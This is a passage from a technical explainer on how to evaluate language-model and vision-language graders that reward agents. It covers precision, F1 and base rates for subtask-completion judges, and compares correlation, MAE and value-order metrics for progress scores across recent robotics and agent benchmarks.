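
If two agents' true shares differ by Δ*x*, the grader's estimates of those shares therefore differ by *J* × Δ*x*, where *J* = recall + specificity − 1. This quantity is called Youden's *J* and equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

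The same formula shows how much an agent's reward rises when the agent really improves. With the given list, *J* is 0.46. Suppose one agent completes a subtask on 20 of every 1,000 steps and a better agent on 40. The grader would reward the first about 45 times and the second about 54 times. The better agent completes twice as many subtasks but gets only about a fifth more reward, because most of the rewards given to both agents are mistakes.

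### What happens when completions are rare

A grader with a precision of 0.97 can still produce that last result because precision depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the right answer is yes. The CALM sample has a base rate of 67% only because its makers balanced it. In a real run, most steps complete no subtask. If an agent finishes all four subtasks of the key-and-door task in 200 steps, the base rate is 2%.

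At that rate, 10,000 steps include 200 completions, of which the model with the given list finds about 99. It wrongly accepts 3 in 85 of the other 9,800 steps, or about 346. Its precision is therefore 99 / (99 + 346), or 0.22, so nearly four in five of the rewards it gives are false, even though its recall and specificity have not changed. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

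| Base rate | Precision, given list | Precision, own list | F1, given list | F1, own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (the CALM sample) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The ranking by F1 has already reversed at a base rate of 20%. At 2%, the precision of the model with its own list is barely above the base rate, so a yes from it tells us almost nothing. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.73 and 0.59 in every row. Plain accuracy is still useless, but it now favours a grader that always answers no. At 2%, that grader is right 98% of the time, and the model with the given list only 96%.

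These projections are rough. Three false positives among 85 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. At a base rate of 2%, precision would be 0.46 at the low end of that range and 0.09 at the high end. A balanced sample measures precision poorly when completions are rare, because it contains few of the negative cases that matter most. The projections also assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate on ordinary steps as on the sampled ones. A random policy mostly makes aimless moves, but an agent that has learned something will more often stand in front of the door holding the key, and such near misses are probably easier to mistake for success.

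How rare completions are depends on the agent and the environment. In Wang and colleagues' desktop tasks, agents spent on average between 5 and 21 steps on each subtask they completed, so the base rate of completion over those steps was between about 20% and 5%. A small network just starting to learn a grid world may complete a subtask once in several hundred steps.

The score also depends on the question in the prompt. CALM asks whether a subtask is achieved in this transition, while Hounwanou and colleagues ask whether it is satisfied now. If an agent picks up the key at step 20 of 100 and keeps it, the correct answer is yes at one step for CALM's question and at 81 steps for the other. A grader that always answers yes would score an F1 of 0.02 on the first question and 0.90 on the second.

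F1 also depends on whether answers are counted per transition or per subtask. In the given-list setting, each CALM prompt asks about two subtasks, but the tables count one verdict per transition. If each subtask were scored separately, the 256 transitions would give 512 answers, of which 171 should be yes. The base rate of yes would fall to 33%, and the F1 of always answering yes would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

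Pooling the subtasks can hide a total failure on one of them. With the given list, Llama 3 70B found 85 completions and missed 86, in a sample that holds roughly 85 key pickups and 85 unlocked doors. Its recall of 0.50 could mean that it caught half of each, or every key and no doors. The second possibility is plausible because, in the examples that Pignatelli and colleagues print, the game shows a message when the agent picks up the key but not when it unlocks the door. One of their prompts also names the subtask "open the door", and in NetHack a door that has just been unlocked is still shut. If the model did miss every door, an agent trained on its answers would learn to fetch the key but get no reward for using it.

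### When the model writes its own list

The model was answering different questions when its false positives rose from 3 to 66, so the increase does not mean that it became worse at reading the screen. Pignatelli and colleagues print six models' responses to one transition, which seems to be a plain move. Five of the six responses contain at least one yes. Llama 3 70B lists "Avoid obstacles" and marks it as achieved because the agent did not hit a wall. Mixtral likewise marks "Movement" as achieved. Neither statement is false, but both would count as false positives because the human list contains only the key and the door.

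Other answers are wrong no matter which list they are scored against. Llama 3 8B marks "Find a ladder or staircase down" as achieved on the grounds that the agent is now closer to it, which treats progress as completion.

The mismatch can also inflate a score. CALM counts a true positive when both the model and the annotator mark a subtask as achieved. If the annotator marks that the agent picked up the key, and the model marks only that the agent avoided obstacles, the two may still be counted as agreeing. Pignatelli and colleagues do not explain how they matched the models' own subtasks to the human ones, so some of the 165 true positives could be coincidences. They concede that the comparison "can be unfair", but defend it as a check on whether models reason about a task as people do.

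Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-14B write plans for 20 MiniGrid tasks and compared them with hand-written plans. The model's plans covered 54.8% of the hand-written subtasks, and on average 5.3 of the 8 items in each plan matched nothing in the hand-written one. A program counted an item as a match if it contained at least half of the main words in the hand-written item, so the program would have missed some paraphrases.

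A single F1 score therefore combines whether the model's answers are true with whether its subtasks are worth rewarding. A model can be right that an agent has completed "Avoid obstacles", but the subtask is a poor one to reward because it rewards the agent for wandering about an empty room. To measure whether the answers are true, a person has to check each yes against the subtask as the model worded it, while measuring whether the subtasks are worth rewarding requires a judgement of the list itself. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the list in advance. A language model drafts the subtasks and people correct them before graders and human annotators judge the same items.

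### False payments and missed ones

No measure in the table accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the two sets of CALM answers are used as rewards, and completions occur on one step in fifty. Per 10,000 steps, the model with its own list would miss about 94 fewer completions but give about 7,260 more false rewards. It is the better choice only if a missed reward does at least 78 times as much harm as a false one. On the balanced sample, it has 80 fewer misses and 63 more false rewards, so it is the better choice even if the two errors are about equally harmful.

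Repeated queries make the difference larger. Suppose a program queries the model at every step about whether the agent holds the key, and gives the reward at the first yes. With a false positive rate of 3 in 85 and independent errors, the chance of a false reward during the 19 steps before the agent reaches the key is 1 − (82/85)¹⁹, or 49%. A miss is less serious, because the program queries the model again at the next step. With a recall of 0.50, the chance of three misses in a row is about one in eight. This holds only if the errors are independent. A model that does not recognise an unlocked door will probably miss it every time, so the agent would never receive the reward.

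By this reasoning, choosing a grader by balanced accuracy can lead to the wrong choice for a reward. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 cases are positive. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. A has the higher balanced accuracy, and choosing it is sensible for their purpose of estimating how often different models misbehave. If the judges were used to give rewards, however, A would give 133 wrong rewards and 63 correct ones, while B would give 69 wrong and 47 correct.

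Training experiments mostly support this caution about false positives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) and *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) both found false positives more harmful than false negatives, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that false positives could ruin training if they followed a pattern the agent could learn. For purely random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the milder condition that learning goes in the right direction whenever *J* is above zero, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found no general reason to prefer precision to recall.

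A designer can often reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, or the reverse, without changing the model. A program reads the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" and gives the reward only if that probability exceeds a threshold. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics project, found that a vision-language model judged too many runs successful when its direct answer was used. Requiring a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs.

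The threshold should reflect how harmful misses and false alarms are, and the one with the best F1 may not. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues that weighted a miss twenty times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold with the highest F1 had the worst weighted error of the five they compared, because it was too strict for that weighting. Where the main risk is rewarding subtasks that weren't completed, the same threshold could instead be too lenient.

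## How is a graded progress score compared with the reference?

A progress score can be nearly right, so counting right and wrong answers is not enough. If the reference is 0.5, a grader that outputs 0.45 has made a much smaller mistake than one that outputs 0. Researchers mostly use four statistics. Three are correlations, which measure whether the grader's scores and the reference scores rise and fall together, and the fourth measures the distance between them.

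A short run of the key-and-door task shows how they differ. In this version the agent can drop the key. It picks up the key at step 2, drops it at step 4, picks it up again at step 5, unlocks the door at step 6 and gets no further. The reference progress over the eight steps is 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

### Four statistics

Let *x*ₜ be the reference at step *t*, *y*ₜ the grader's score, and x̄ and ȳ their means over the run. The Pearson correlation is

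*r* = Σ(*x*ₜ − x̄)(*y*ₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x*ₜ − x̄)² × Σ(*y*ₜ − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the reference, and −1 if the line falls. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation, because the formula subtracts the mean from each set of scores and divides by the standard deviation.

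Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Equal values each get the average of their ranks. In the example, the two zeros get rank 1.5, the three values of 0.25 get rank 4 and the three values of 0.5 get rank 7. This statistic also depends only on the order of the scores, not on the spacing between them.

Kendall's tau-b looks at pairs of steps. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the grader and the reference put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. With *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in total, of which *T*ₓ are tied in the reference and *T*ᵧ in the grader's scores,

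τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*ₓ)(*N* − *T*ᵧ)).

If there are no ties, a tau-b of 0.8 means that the grader ordered 90% of the pairs correctly.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is (1/*n*) Σ|*y*ₜ − *x*ₜ|, the average size of the gap between the score and the reference. It reflects differences in offset and scale, but it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or whether they move when the reference does.

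The table applies all four to the eight-step run.

| Grader | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Tau-b | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 0.3 | 0.3, 0.55, 0.55, 0.3, 0.55, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Halves everything | 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Spaces the levels badly | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
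| Misses the dropped key | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Uses finer steps | 0.05, 0.25, 0.27, 0.1, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Always answers 0.25 | 0.25 at every step | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.16 |

The grader that always adds 0.3 has a perfect score on every correlation but the highest MAE of the six. The grader that never changes its answer has about half that error, although its scores give no information about the run. Its correlations are undefined because its scores don't vary, which makes the formulas divide by zero. The grader that misses the run's only setback has the smallest error. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) states that "progress fidelity is not a single property", so some recent work, such as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), reports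 both MAE and Spearman's correlation.

Like F1, MAE needs a baseline. If the reference rises evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 gives an MAE of 0.25. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to rate camera frames on a scale of eleven values from 0 to 1, using each frame's position in the video as its label. Training reduced the MAE from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven values, as the training frames were, always answering 0.5 would have given a lower MAE of 0.273.

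The trained model's scores were still informative. On 80 simulated runs by the original robot policy, they had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with signals from the simulator when the frames of all runs were pooled. The average correlation within a single run was 0.58, and a reward for individual steps depends on this figure. The pooled correlation is higher because it also reflects differences between runs, and it is easier to tell a successful run from a hopeless one than to follow the progress of either. A second grader, which judged completion, had a much wider gap on runs by a policy after further training, with correlations of 0.76 pooled and 0.33 within runs.

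### When a constant offset matters

An offset of 0.3 is harmless if the program uses only differences between scores. When the agent picks up the key, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.55, and a program that rewards the change gives 0.25, as it would with the reference. Potential-based shaping rewards such changes. The offset also doesn't affect which of several attempts at one task scores highest, provided it is the same for every attempt.

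It does harm when the program compares a score with a fixed number. Suppose the agent stops when its score reaches 0.9. In the second room, one step from the goal, the reference is 0.75 but the grader outputs 1.05, so the agent stops before finishing the task. Thresholds like this are common. *HELP* (2026), a robotics paper, counts a run as successful if its final progress is at least 90 on a scale where 100 means complete. The grader that halves every score causes the opposite error, because its scores never reach such a threshold even when the task is finished.

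An offset also matters if the program gives the agent the score itself as reward at every step. Wu and colleagues do this, querying the grader every ten steps and repeating its last score in between. An agent that stands still for 200 steps gets no reward under the reference but 60 points with the offset, which is more than an agent gets if it finishes the task in 20 steps and ends its run there.

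Comparisons between tasks are a third case. If a grader adds 0.3 to scores on kitchen tasks but not on web tasks, it will rank a kitchen run that is 40% done above a web run that is 60% done. Averaging the correlations within each run cannot reveal this error.

*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error that is close to a pure offset. The study tested five graders on 120 robot videos that people had divided into 552 subtasks. Each grader received the instruction for the current subtask, and a program then placed its score on the scale for the whole task. When the program started each subtask at its true position, the grader ProgressLM had an MAE of 4.2 points out of 100. When the program started each subtask where the grader's previous estimate had ended, errors carried over from one subtask to the next and the MAE rose to 16.7. The rank correlation, measured here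 against elapsed time, was 0.99 in both cases. Without any subtask instructions, ProgressLM had a correlation of 0.74 and an MAE of 18.0, so adding the instructions and starting from previous estimates raised the correlation to nearly 1 but reduced the MAE by only 7%.

### Why a coarse reference produces ties

The key-and-door reference has only five possible values, and a run may spend dozens of steps at one of them. In the eight-step run, the reference ties 7 of the 28 pairs of steps. The grader with finer-grained scores orders all the other 21 pairs correctly. It also sensibly raises its score as the agent carries the key towards the door, but the reference doesn't change during those steps, so the extra detail lowers the grader's tau-b. No grader that gives eight different scores can exceed a tau-b of 0.87 or a Spearman correlation of 0.94 on this run.

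The highest possible correlation is even lower when an agent makes little progress. Suppose it spends 180 of 200 steps without the key and the last 20 holding it. About 82% of all pairs of steps are tied in the reference, so a grader that gave every step a different score, in perfect order, would get a tau-b of 0.43 and a Spearman correlation of 0.52. If the agent never picks up the key, the reference is constant and every correlation is undefined. Dropping such runs from the average removes the complete failures, where a false report of progress would be most obvious.

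A correlation of 0.5 on one benchmark may represent better grading than 0.8 on another, so two graders should be compared on the same runs. A finer reference, such as a distance measured in a simulator, removes most ties in the reference scores, but someone must decide how much progress each centimetre represents.

### What recent benchmarks report

In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built PROGRESS-BENCH from recordings of people steering robots. It contains 3,325 camera images from 240 runs. With each image, the model receives a demonstration of the whole task, either as pictures labelled with progress values or as a list of written steps. The model must output a progress percentage, or "N/A" if the demonstration and the image do not match. The reference gives each step of the demonstration a progress value and interpolates evenly between steps.

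The researchers tested 13 existing models and trained one of their own, ProgressLM-3B. For images that have a valid answer, they report three statistics: a normalised error in per cent, Spearman's correlation within each run, and the share of images that the model wrongly refused to score. The table shows some of the results. The existing models answered directly, without a prompt to reason first, whereas ProgressLM-3B was trained to write out its reasoning before giving a score.

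| Model | Error, pictures | Correlation, pictures | Refusals, pictures | Error, text | Correlation, text | Refusals, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 0.89 | 1.3% | 23.6 | 0.56 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 | 0.81 | 0.3% | 25.1 | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Intern3.5-VL-38B | 35.2 | 0.57 | 37.1% | 26.5 | 0.23 | 43.1% |
| Intern3.5-VL-14B | 65.2 | −0.22 | 0.2% | 39.5 | 0.10 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 64.5 | 0.32 | 5.2% | 59.3 | undefined | 12.5% |
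| ProgressLM-3B | 13.8 | 0.90 | 8.5% | 21.2 | 0.64 | 5.6% |

Written demonstrations are harder because the model has to work out what the scene should look like after each step. In one example, two steps both involve a pot's lid and differ only in whether the pumpkin is still inside.

With written steps, Intern3.5-VL-38B has an error close to GPT-5's but less than half its correlation, and it refuses to score 43% of the images. If the model refuses the hard cases, its error and correlation can look better than they would if it scored every image. With picture demonstrations, a prompt to reason in two stages cut this model's refusals from 37.1% to 0.8%, while its error rose from 35.2 to 56.6 and its correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.26. The prompt may have made the model worse at scoring, or the model may have guessed on images it would otherwise have refused.

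Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute many of the low correlations to the limited range of scores the models output. Some models output 0% or 100% almost every time, some reuse a few values, and others stay near 50%. These patterns create ties, and if a model gives the same score throughout a run, the correlation is undefined.

PROGRESS-BENCH has few setbacks because it uses competent demonstrations. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) created setbacks on purpose by inserting random actions into expert runs in a simulated kitchen, then either ending the run or steering the robot back towards the expert's path. This produced 543 videos of 27 tasks. The reference score combines the distance from the gripper to the object, the distance from the object to its destination, and the distance to a later point on the expert's path. A person sets the weight of the first two for each subtask.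 The formula then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. As printed, it takes the largest and smallest distances from the same run, so a gripper that never reached the object would still score 1 at its closest approach. Within a subtask, this rescaling doesn't affect Pearson's correlation, but it does affect measures of absolute error.

ROVER divides a task into subtasks and shows the model at most three frames at a time. Schroeder and colleagues compared it with two methods that put the whole video into one prompt, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for all three. On nearly expert runs, each method's scores had a correlation near or above 0.5 with the simulator values in most groups of tasks. On incomplete runs, the whole-video methods' scores were far from the reference, and ROVER's were closer. When asked whether particular events had happened, the whole-video methods identified nearly all the real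 ones, but only 20% to 50% of the events they reported had occurred.

The second statistic in this work is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared errors. On the nearly expert runs it was mostly below 200. A distance of 200 corresponds to a typical error of 37 points on a scale of 100 over 30 frames, but 26 points over 60 frames, so L2 distances are not comparable between videos of different lengths. These figures also show that a correlation of 0.5 can occur alongside very large errors.

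Newer graders still do worse on runs with setbacks. The Video Progress Benchmark separates expert runs from runs with at least one setback. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) reports a score based on rank correlation for its grader, NimCritic. On familiar tasks, NimCritic scored 0.88 on expert runs and 0.66 on runs with setbacks. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.83 and 0.67, so setbacks lowered the score more than unfamiliar tasks did.

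*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to error statistics: an instruction does not fix the progress scale. Reaching for a drawer and touching it might count as 20% of the task under one scheme and 60% under another. If a grader is not given the scale, its MAE partly measures how well it guessed the reference's scale. The *Yuheng* grader therefore receives pictures from one demonstration, each labelled with a progress value *p*ᵢ. It estimates the probability πᵢ that the current image belongs with each picture and outputs Σ πᵢ*p*ᵢ. Changing the labels changes the scale without retraining. On the paper's benchmark, which balances successful, clumsy, failed and truncated runs, the larger version of the grader agreed with the reference better than GPT-6 Astra did and had smaller errors.

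### A stated number or the probability of a word

Models in PROGRESS-BENCH tend to give certain values, which suggests that a model may recognise progress better than it can express it as a number. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a token probability instead of asking the model to write a number. It shows the model the video up to a given moment, with a statement that the robot completes the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True". Repeating this for increasingly long portions of the video gives a curve.

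They compared it with Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a model sees the frames in shuffled order and gives each one a progress percentage. The main test used 497 successful runs of 113 tasks on four kinds of robot. The reference scores were based on where people had marked the start and end of each subtask. The first five rows below come from that test. The last four come from successful demonstrations in 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings.

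| Test | Model | Method | Tau-b | Pearson | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 tasks | Molmo2-8B | Stated percentages | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 113 tasks | Molmo2-8B | Probability of "True" | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 113 tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B | Stated percentages | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 113 tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B | Probability of "True" | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 113 tasks | Qwen3-VL-32B | Probability of "True" | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
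| Open X | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated percentages | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Open X | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probability of "True" | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Open X | Qwen3-VL-8B | Probability of "True" | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Open X | Qwen3-VL-32B | Probability of "True" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Chen and colleagues also report value-order correlation, which uses the order of the frames as the reference. The statistics rank the two Qwen models in the last two rows differently, because the larger model orders the frames better but has the larger error.

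For the open models, reading the probability has a large advantage, but the two methods differ in more than the form of the answer. GVL gives its model all the frames in one prompt, out of order. TOPReward gives its model the frames in order, with a separate prompt for each point on the curve. A test of the answer format alone would keep the frames and their order fixed.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated percentages did better than reading probabilities. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat formatting imposed by Gemini's interface is the cause. When they added such formatting to the prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, its value-order correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.50, so the method needs to be checked on each model. Stronger models may also be better at stating numbers, in which case the advantage of reading probabilities will shrink.

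The raw probability can't be used directly as a progress score, so Chen and colleagues rescale each run's values to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1. On 150 successful runs paired with the right instruction, the average log-probability was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%. Rescaling requires the whole run, so a program cannot do it while the agent is working. It also assumes that the run succeeded. In the eight-step run, rescaling a perfect grader's scores would give the unlocked door a score of 1, as if the task were finished, and produce an MAE of 0.28. For rewards and for comparing runs, Chen and colleagues use the values without rescaling.

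A related signal exists for agents that work through text. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. For an action *a* in state *s*, the "progress advantage" is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = β log(π*(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*)),

where π* is the trained model's probability for the action, π_ref is the earlier model's and β is a constant from training. The score is positive if training made the action more likely. Taking the ratio matters because the text of a tool call is rare in ordinary language, so a plain probability would penalise even correct calls.

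In theory, this ratio equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the trained model's average action in that state. It therefore concerns the value of a single step rather than the level of completion, so no number on its scale means "half done". In the eight-step run, the closest comparison would be with the changes in the reference score between steps (0.25, 0, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0), although these measure completion rather than value.

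Oh and colleagues tested the signal against outcomes and known errors instead of subtask scores. When they used it to choose one of eight attempts by a small Gemma model, the average success rate over four benchmarks was 38.8%, compared with 33.1% for a random choice and 45.4% for a perfect one. They also measured how often a successful run scores above a failed one (AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5). On 50 simulated airline-service tasks, the signal scored between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the agent. On 114 retail tasks it scored between 0.66 and 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same runs, did better for three of the four agents. These results are somewhat favourable to the signal because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, although a single fixed rule also beat the baselines.

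The theory also assumes that training reached its optimum and that π_ref is the model from which training started. Developers often do not release that model. Oh and colleagues trained their own agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so they had the true starting model. When they used it as π_ref, choosing among 128 attempts by the signal found a successful run for each of the 64 test puzzles. Choosing by the signal was only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random when they used a related base model instead.

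## Why can a high correlation hide a useless score?

A program that ignores the agent and only counts steps would output 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8 on the eight-step run of the key-and-door task. These scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the reference, a Spearman correlation of 0.82, a tau-b of 0.70 and a mean absolute error of 0.18. A grader that gives eight different scores can reach at most 0.94 for Spearman and 0.87 for tau-b, so the counter gets most of the way to both maximums. Yet its score rises from 0.3 to 0.4 at step 4, when the agent drops the key.

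The correlations are high because the reference and the step counter both tend to rise during the run. Any two quantities that rise over the same period are correlated, whether or not one depends on the other. The effect is stronger in a run without setbacks: if the agent spends equal time at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the counter's Pearson correlation with the reference is 0.97. A grader with a correlation of 0.9 on such runs may detect every subtask, or it may respond only to how long the run has lasted. Its correlation should therefore be compared with the step counter's, just as an F1 score should be compared with that of a grader that always answers yes.

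In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (2023), de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues made this comparison for neural networks, not language models, that estimate how much of an activity in a video is complete. For each frame number, the counter predicted the average progress of the training videos at that frame. On cooking videos, none of the five networks beat the counter, and all five did at least as well when the researchers replaced every frame with random noise. On videos of gallbladder surgery, where the visible instruments reveal the phase of the operation, two networks did slightly better than the counter. All five beat it on artificial videos of a filling progress bar, so they could use the images when these clearly showed progress.

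### Changes as well as levels

The shared trend disappears when we compare the changes between steps instead of the levels. In the eight-step run, the reference rises three times and falls once, while the counter rises by 0.1 at every step. The next table compares the counter with four graders from the earlier example. Its last column shows how many of the reference's four non-zero changes each grader matches in direction.

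| Grader | Pearson, levels | Pearson, changes | Directions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Uses finer steps | 0.96 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Misses the dropped key | 0.91 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Spaces the levels badly | 0.91 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Step counter | 0.80 | undefined | 3 |

The grader that misses the dropped key gets only one of eight levels wrong, but two of seven changes, because it misses both the fall and the recovery. The badly spaced grader gets every direction right, but its correlation of changes is slightly lower than the first grader's because it raises its score by 0.8 when the agent unlocks the door. The counter gets three of four directions right because three of the four are rises, so falls need to be scored separately.

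Comparing changes is sensitive to noise and timing. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has an error with standard deviation σ√2, while the true change over one step is usually small. A grader that reports every change one step late also does badly.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 graders could tell rising progress from falling progress. It used 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies, in which people had marked when each condition of the task was met or lost. For every one-second interval in which the reference rose or fell, a program checked whether the grader's score moved the same way. About 90% of these changes were rises, so always answering "rising" would be right about 90% of the time, more often than any of the graders. That strategy would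 have a macro-F1 of 0.47 over rises and falls, but about half of the specialised robotics graders scored lower with a single camera. The best macro-F1 was 0.63, from GPT-6.1 Sol comparing two images at a time. It detected 36% of the falls, and about a third of the falls it reported were real.

### Frame order as the reference

Most robot recordings have no marked subtasks, so researchers often use the order of the frames as the reference. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced a grader, GVL, and a measure called value-order correlation (VOC), which is the rank correlation between a grader's scores and the order of the frames. They assume that an expert makes steady progress, so frame *t* of a video with *T* frames has a progress of *t*/*T*.

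VOC is easy to compute because it requires no labels, no simulator and no agent training. Earlier researchers had often judged such graders by looking at a few curves. With VOC, Ma, Hejna and colleagues could test GVL on 1,000 runs from 50 public datasets and on 500 recordings of 250 tasks for a two-armed robot. By February 2026, Chen and colleagues described VOC as standard practice.

A step counter has a VOC of exactly 1 on every run, even without the run's length as an input. This weakens any claim about quality that rests on VOC alone. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026), for example, reports a VOC of 0.97 for its own reward and 0.69 for a rival's on a window-locking task, and concludes that its reward signal is of higher quality. The higher figure shows that the reward rises more steadily during a successful run, but not how it would respond if the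 robot failed to lock the window.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues knew of this shortcut. When they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames in order, its percentages rose steadily whether the run had succeeded or failed, so GVL shuffles the frames. It keeps only the first frame in place to mark where the run began, because many videos look just as plausible backwards.

VOC is also lower when a grader correctly reports a setback. On the eight-step run, a grader that reproduces the reference exactly has a VOC of 0.82, a grader that misses the dropped key has 0.91, and the counter has 1.00. Some of the gap comes from tied scores, but the ranking is still the reverse of what we want. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore computes VOC only on clean successful runs and separately measures how far the score drops and rebounds around a retry. *ProcVLM* (2026) also limits VOC to successes. For a failed run,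 it takes the first frame with the highest score as the point where the run went wrong and compares this with the point a person marked. A counter always peaks at the last frame, so it does badly on this test unless the failure comes near the end. Even on clean runs, VOC suits only tasks whose frames have one natural order, which excludes wiping and stirring.

A model's VOC on expert runs may not predict how well it judges poor ones. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) trained the same image-and-text model with six different objectives and tested each version twice. The first test measured VOC on 50 expert runs per task. In the second, the model saw pairs of moments from random and clumsy runs and had to pick the one with the higher true reward. On opening a drawer, one version had a VOC of 0.80 but picked correctly in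 only 48% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. On opening a door, another version had a VOC of 0.10 but picked correctly in 65%.

A low VOC is also ambiguous, because it may result from a bad grader or a bad run. Some methods therefore hold the grader fixed and use VOC to judge the run. Ma, Hejna and colleagues classified a simulated run as successful if its VOC was at least 0.5, and this was right 71% of the time when about half of the runs had succeeded. In *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model ranks the recent frames by progress every 15 steps, and the agent's reward is the correlation between this ranking and the true order. The program shuffles the frames first, because a model that had only learned to rank later frames higher would otherwise give every sequence of actions the full reward.

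### Playing the run backwards

If a grader responds to the state of the task, its scores should fall when the video of a successful run plays in reverse. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used this check on VLAC, a grader that compares two images and outputs a signed change in progress. The program adds up the changes by the rule

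*v*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ₋₁ + *c*ᵢ(1 − *v*ᵢ₋₁),

where *c*ᵢ is the predicted change as a share of the work that remains. It then repeats this with every pair of images swapped. The reversed score, VROC, is high if the total falls as the video runs backwards. A model that always judges the second image to be further along would have a VOC of 1 and a VROC of −1.

On Bridge, a robot dataset that was also in its training data, the larger VLAC model had a VOC of 0.97 and a VROC of 0.99. On unfamiliar recordings of human hands, a version trained without one large collection of human videos had a VOC of 0.58, which looks respectable, but a VROC of −0.41, so it tended to report progress whether the recording played forward or backward. Zhai and colleagues combine the two figures in a harmonic mean. That formula doesn't work when one figure is negative, and here it gives −2.8 on a scale that should end at −1.

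Much of GVL's low score on DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings, was probably due to the grader rather than the data. GVL's average VOC there was −0.01, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues took as a sign of poor data after finding many bad camera angles. But VLAC, which had trained on part of DROID, had a VOC of 0.92 and a VROC of 0.94.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) plays each successful run forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. Its Cycle-VOC metric averages the score's correlation with rising progress in the first half and its correlation with falling progress in the second. A counter keeps rising throughout, so it gets 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, which average to 0. In another test, the robot repeats an action or returns to a scene that looks the same as before, and the score should keep rising because more of the work is done. The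 table shows results for five graders that saw no example of the task. The counter's row follows from the formulas.

| Grader | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Recurring scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
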